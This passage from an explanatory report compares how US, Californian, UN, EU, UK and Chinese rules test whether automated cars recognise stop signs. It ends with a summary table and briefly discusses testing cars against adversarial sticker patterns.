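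Once cars are on the road, NHTSA has stronger powers. Since 2021 it has ordered companies to report certain crashes involving driver assistance or automated driving. They had reported 419 by 15 January 2023, according to Gao's master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Adversarial Attacks against the Perception System of Autonomous Vehicles*. Driver assistance was involved in 263 of the crashes and all 18 deaths. The counts come without the distance driven, so they can't be used to calculate crash rates. They also exclude cases where a car runs a stop sign without crashing.

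If a manufacturer decides that its cars have a safety defect, it must tell NHTSA within five working days and fix the cars free of charge. NHTSA can also investigate, demand records and order a recall. A car can have a defect even if it meets every federal standard, which is why NHTSA could act on Tesla's rolling stops and on Waymo's failures at school buses. But the law sets no miss rate above which a detector counts as defective, and investigations usually start only after something has gone wrong on the road.

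### Federal plans and bills

NHTSA intends to write driving tests for automated cars. In its entry in the Office of Management and Budget's list of planned rules, the agency acknowledges that there is no uniform way to assess their safety. It wants to identify "behavioral competencies", meaning things the car must be able to do, and to test them in objective, practicable and repeatable ways. Stopping at a stop sign would be an obvious candidate, although the entry doesn't name any specific manoeuvre.

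Morrison says in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) that he aims to finish the rule before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. He wants a manufacturer to be able to "know with certainty" whether its vehicle passes.

The first step, a notice asking for public comment, was due in October 2026. Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026), dated 19 November, describes two regulatory actions from late October, one on tyres and the other on lighting, and neither is that notice. Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles* explains that the lighting proposal would drop the requirement for manual controls such as turn-signal levers in cars that only software drives. It would also standardise optional cyan lamps that show when a car is driving itself. The proposal includes no test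 of how well a car recognises signs.

The main bill in Congress is the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, which relies on safety cases. The law firm Sidley, in *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, describes it as potentially the first federal statute dedicated to the safety of automated vehicles. According to Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills* (2026), the bill would create federal standards by September 2027 and override state restrictions.

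At a hearing, Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected that companies would not have to submit their safety cases routinely, Smart Cities Dive reported. If the final law did not require this, a company could set its own target for missed stop signs, and NHTSA might not see the target or the evidence until it had a reason to ask.

A House subcommittee sent the bill to the full committee by 12 votes to 11, according to CongressDocket, a site that tracks legislation. The Motor Vehicle Modernization Act had broader support, and the full committee approved it by 48 votes to 1. Its provisions include emergency braking for cyclists and motorcyclists and action against misleading claims about automation, according to Consumer Reports (2026). Both chambers of Congress must still pass each bill before it can become law.

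### California

States decide whether driverless cars may use their roads. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and deployment. The state's Public Utilities Commission licenses paid rides. A company applying to deploy must certify that its cars are designed to obey California traffic law within their operational design domain. That law covers stop signs, but the state sets no limit on how often a car may miss one. Driver-assistance systems need no such permit because a human is still driving.

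Police could not easily ticket a car with no driver. Under a California law passed in 2024, an officer can, from 1 July 2026, send the company a notice of noncompliance, which the company must forward to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within 72 hours. The department can restrict or suspend the company's permit. Many violations will still not lead to a notice, because an officer has to learn of each one.

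### United Nations regulations

Many countries, including EU members, the UK and Japan, belong to a 1958 UN agreement under which they write common vehicle regulations and recognise each other's approvals. The United States does not belong to it.

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, a level 3 system for roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and separate opposing traffic. Such roads rarely have stop signs, but the regulation does require a system limited to 60 km/h to detect road users at least 46 m ahead. The technical service checks this during the driving tests. A car needs about 44 m to stop from that speed, assuming a one-second reaction time and braking at 5 m/s². Regulators could use the same calculation to set a minimum detection distance for stop signs.

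Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers driver assistance systems that control both steering and speed. The manufacturer must describe what the system can and cannot handle, and the driver remains responsible for stopping. The regulation sets no detection rate for stop signs.

A new regulation would cover automated driving systems in general. The UN's vehicle-rules forum voted for it on 24 June 2026, and Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported the vote as adoption. Under the 1958 agreement, however, member countries can still block it. The United Nations (2026) sent them the draft, provisionally numbered 185, on 30 July, and it becomes law six months later unless more than a fifth of them object. It therefore cannot take effect before the end of January 2027.

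*First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) explains that the forum adopted a companion text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, on the same day. The regulation falls under a separate 1998 agreement, which the United States has joined, and takes effect in a country only through that country's own rules. Canada is expected to update its standards in the coming years.

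According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the companion text requires manufacturers to run a safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, write a safety case, and monitor and report on their vehicles after deployment. Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* that the text prescribes no single performance figure. One manufacturer could therefore argue for a limit of one missed stop sign in a million and another for one in ten million, and an authority could accept both.

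The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the rules but called them the beginning of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology.

### The European Union's rules for automated cars

EU Regulation 2022/1426 sets out how authorities approve fully automated vehicles, such as driverless shuttles. The vehicle must follow traffic rules, and the manufacturer must show that it is acceptably safe overall. The regulation suggests a limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation.

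Suppose a car passes ten stop signs an hour and, as the error budget assumes, about one missed sign in 8,000 leads to a fatal crash. If missed signs were the car's only cause of deaths, it could miss one sign in 12,500 and still meet that guide figure. The example requirement used in earlier sections, one in 3.3 million, is more than 250 times stricter. A whole-vehicle target therefore can't be used to judge a detector until someone decides how much of the permitted risk to allot to missed stop signs.

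The EU's AI Act currently adds no test for stop signs. It requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate and robust, but most of its requirements for such systems do not apply directly to those covered by the EU's vehicle-approval laws. Instead, the European Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules.

### How the EU tests the reading of speed limits

New cars in the EU must have intelligent speed assistance, which shows the speed limit and either warns a driver who exceeds it or slows the car. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets out how to test this system and is the clearest example of a law that requires testing whether a car reads road signs.

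The testing of sign reading has three parts:

1. The technical service chooses at least three different signs that show a speed limit as a number. It places them where such signs do not normally stand, and the car's map must not contain them. A driver passes each one at more than the limit it shows. The car must display the correct limit no later than 2 seconds after passing the sign, every time.
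2. The technical service tests at least three signs that change the limit without stating it as a number that applies, such as a sign that cancels an earlier limit.
3. The car drives 400 km on public roads. Urban roads, rural roads and motorways must each make up at least 25% of the route, and at least 15% of the distance must be in darkness. The car must have the correct limit for at least 90% of the total distance, and for at least 80% on each type of road.

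The technical service and the manufacturer may end the drive after 300 km if the score has settled.

The regulation covers only a catalogue of speed-limit signs for each country, so it does not include stop signs. For example, the Slovenian extract in the European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/* (2021) lists the limit in km/h that the car should report for each sign and class of vehicle.

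The pass marks are also much too low for stop signs. A car can pass despite displaying the wrong speed limit for 40 of the 400 km. If the limit changed every 2 km, that would allow about 20 wrong readings out of 200. The three placed signs add little certainty, because a system that misreads one sign in five would still get all three right about half the time.

The timing is also wrong for stop signs. A car has 2 seconds after passing a sign to recognise it, and at 50 km/h it travels 28 m in that time. This delay does little harm with a speed limit, but a car that recognised a stop sign so late would already be in the junction.

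The tests also avoid most of the conditions that make signs hard to detect. They exclude signs that are badly faded, bent or vandalised, and signs even partly covered by leaves, snow or dirt. They also exclude blinding sun, fog, heavy rain and snow. The car must have a clear view of each placed sign for at least one second. The detectors in the NIST study recognised a sign behind a parked ambulance too late, but the test could exclude such a sign. The regulation does require a warning light if something blocks the sensor, except for temporary causes such as sun glare.

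Some of the rules are worth copying. Because the technical service picks signs that are not on the map, a manufacturer can't pass the first test with map data alone. The manufacturer must also identify difficult situations across the EU and show how the system handles them. The system has to keep meeting the 90% and 80% marks for 14 years after the car was built, and the manufacturer must supply free data updates for the first seven. A one-time test would not catch a camera that later deteriorates or a map that goes out of date.

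The regulation is weaker on monitoring after sale. Manufacturers had to tell the authorities how often drivers switched the system off or overrode it, but not how often it misread a sign. A driver may override a correct limit because she is in a hurry, or a wrong one because she can see the real sign, and the totals combine both cases.

Euro NCAP, a consumer programme that rates the safety of new cars, also awards points to cars that show the speed limit correctly and help the driver keep to it. Those points can influence buyers and therefore manufacturers, but a car that scores badly can still be sold if it meets the law.

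### The United Kingdom and China

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise a vehicle as self-driving if it can drive itself safely and legally. The government must write safety principles that aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a stricter standard than matching the average driver. The Act sets no numerical standard for detecting stop signs. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

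In 2024 China published mandatory standards for cybersecurity, software updates and the data that automated cars record. The recorded data could help investigators establish whether a car had recognised a sign, but none of the three standards requires a particular detection rate. In September 2025 the industry ministry published a draft mandatory standard for driver assistance, planned to take effect in 2027.

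China has come closer than the others to an official stop-sign test. A 2018 trial procedure for companies seeking permits to test automated cars on public roads includes an approach to a stop sign, where the car must stop before the painted line. The test is pass-or-fail, so it shows that a car can respond to a stop sign but does not measure how often it fails to.

### Altered signs

None of these rules specifically requires a test with stickers or projected patterns designed to fool a detector. The EU's speed-assistance tests exclude vandalised signs. UN Regulation 155 requires carmakers to manage cybersecurity risks, which could include such attacks, but does not prescribe a test with altered signs.

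The AI Act's article on accuracy and robustness mentions inputs designed to make a model err, but that article does not apply directly to cars. For now, a carmaker can therefore get approval without testing against such inputs.

Gao argues that vehicle rules focus on the vehicle and its components and neglect outside threats, such as altered signs. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, supported Gao's thesis, so at least one approval authority was aware of the problem. A useful test could use the same attacks on every car. The technical service could cover measured parts of a real sign, then try a few published sticker patterns, and record the distance at which the car confirmed the sign. This would stop a manufacturer from selling a car that well-known patterns reliably fool, although passing would not show that the car could resist a pattern designed against its own detector.

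### Should the law test the detector or the driving?

NHTSA's planned tests would measure how the car drives. The main argument for this approach is that a car can recognize a stop sign and still not stop, as Tesla's rolling stops showed. A recognition test would also be hard to apply to a driving network that has no separate output for signs.

Testing the detector separately could also penalise good designs. A robotaxi that combines a mediocre camera with an accurate map may stop more reliably than one with a better camera and no map. When Morrison explained the plan to drop the brake-pedal requirement, he said he wanted to keep the performance requirements but remove the "design-restricting elements". A legal minimum score for a camera's detector could restrict design in the same way.

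The strongest argument for testing detectors directly is that driving tests include few signs. A car that misses one stop sign in 20 still has about a 60% chance of stopping at ten out of ten. A car that stops may also be responding to the look of the junction instead of the sign. With recordings, examiners can check thousands of real signs, including rare ones that they could never stage in a day. If a driver-assistance system only displays a stop-sign icon, examiners can measure only recognition because there is no braking to test.

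Cameras differ between car models, so a regulator could not fairly test every manufacturer's system on the same recorded images. It would have to choose the signs, have each manufacturer's car record its own approaches to them, and keep the locations secret so that nobody could train a system on those signs.

The two kinds of test can be combined, as under Regulation 157, where examiners check the detection distance while the car is driving. A stop-sign version could use unmapped signs, as the EU's speed-assistance test does. The car would have to stop before the line, and its records would have to show that it confirmed the sign at the required distance, such as 65 m at 35 mph. For a network without a sign output, examiners could compare the car's approaches with and without the sign, as described earlier.

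Even this test could not establish a very low miss rate, because no examiner can stage the ten million approaches that the example requirement would need. An approval test can therefore identify a poor system, but confirming an excellent one would require a law that makes companies report how many stop signs their cars pass and how many they miss, checked against a list of signs compiled without using the detector. Neither the American crash reports nor the EU's reports on speed assistance contain those numbers. The monitoring that the new UN rules require could include them if the authorities ask for them.

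| Jurisdiction or body | Evidence required | When | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | Manufacturer's own declaration that the car meets standards, none of which tests sign recognition | Before sale, with crash reports and defect investigations afterwards | None for signs |
| California | Company certifies that its driverless cars are designed to obey traffic law | Before deployment, with police notices afterwards | None for signs |
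| UN Regulation 157 | Approval tests of automated lane keeping | Before sale | Road users detected at 46 m or more, for systems limited to 60 km/h |
| UN Regulation 171 | Description and tests of driver assistance | Before sale | None for stop signs |
| New UN regulation on automated driving | Safety case, safety management system, tests and monitoring | Before sale and during use, from early 2027 at the earliest | No single performance figure |
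| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Safety assessment and tests of fully automated vehicles | Before sale and during use | Guide figure of one death per 10 million hours |
| EU Regulation 2021/1958 | Placed signs and a 400 km drive, for speed limits only | Before sale, with performance maintained for 14 years | Correct limit for 90% of the distance, and 80% on each road type |
| United Kingdom | Proof that the car can drive itself safely and legally | Before authorisation, once the scheme is in force | None for signs |
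| China | Mandatory standards on security, updates and data, plus a 2018 trial driving test that includes a stop sign | Before sale for the standards, before public-road testing for the trial procedure | Car stops before the line, with no miss rate |
| Euro NCAP (a rating, not law) | Tests of speed-limit display and speed assistance | When it rates a model | Points towards a rating |
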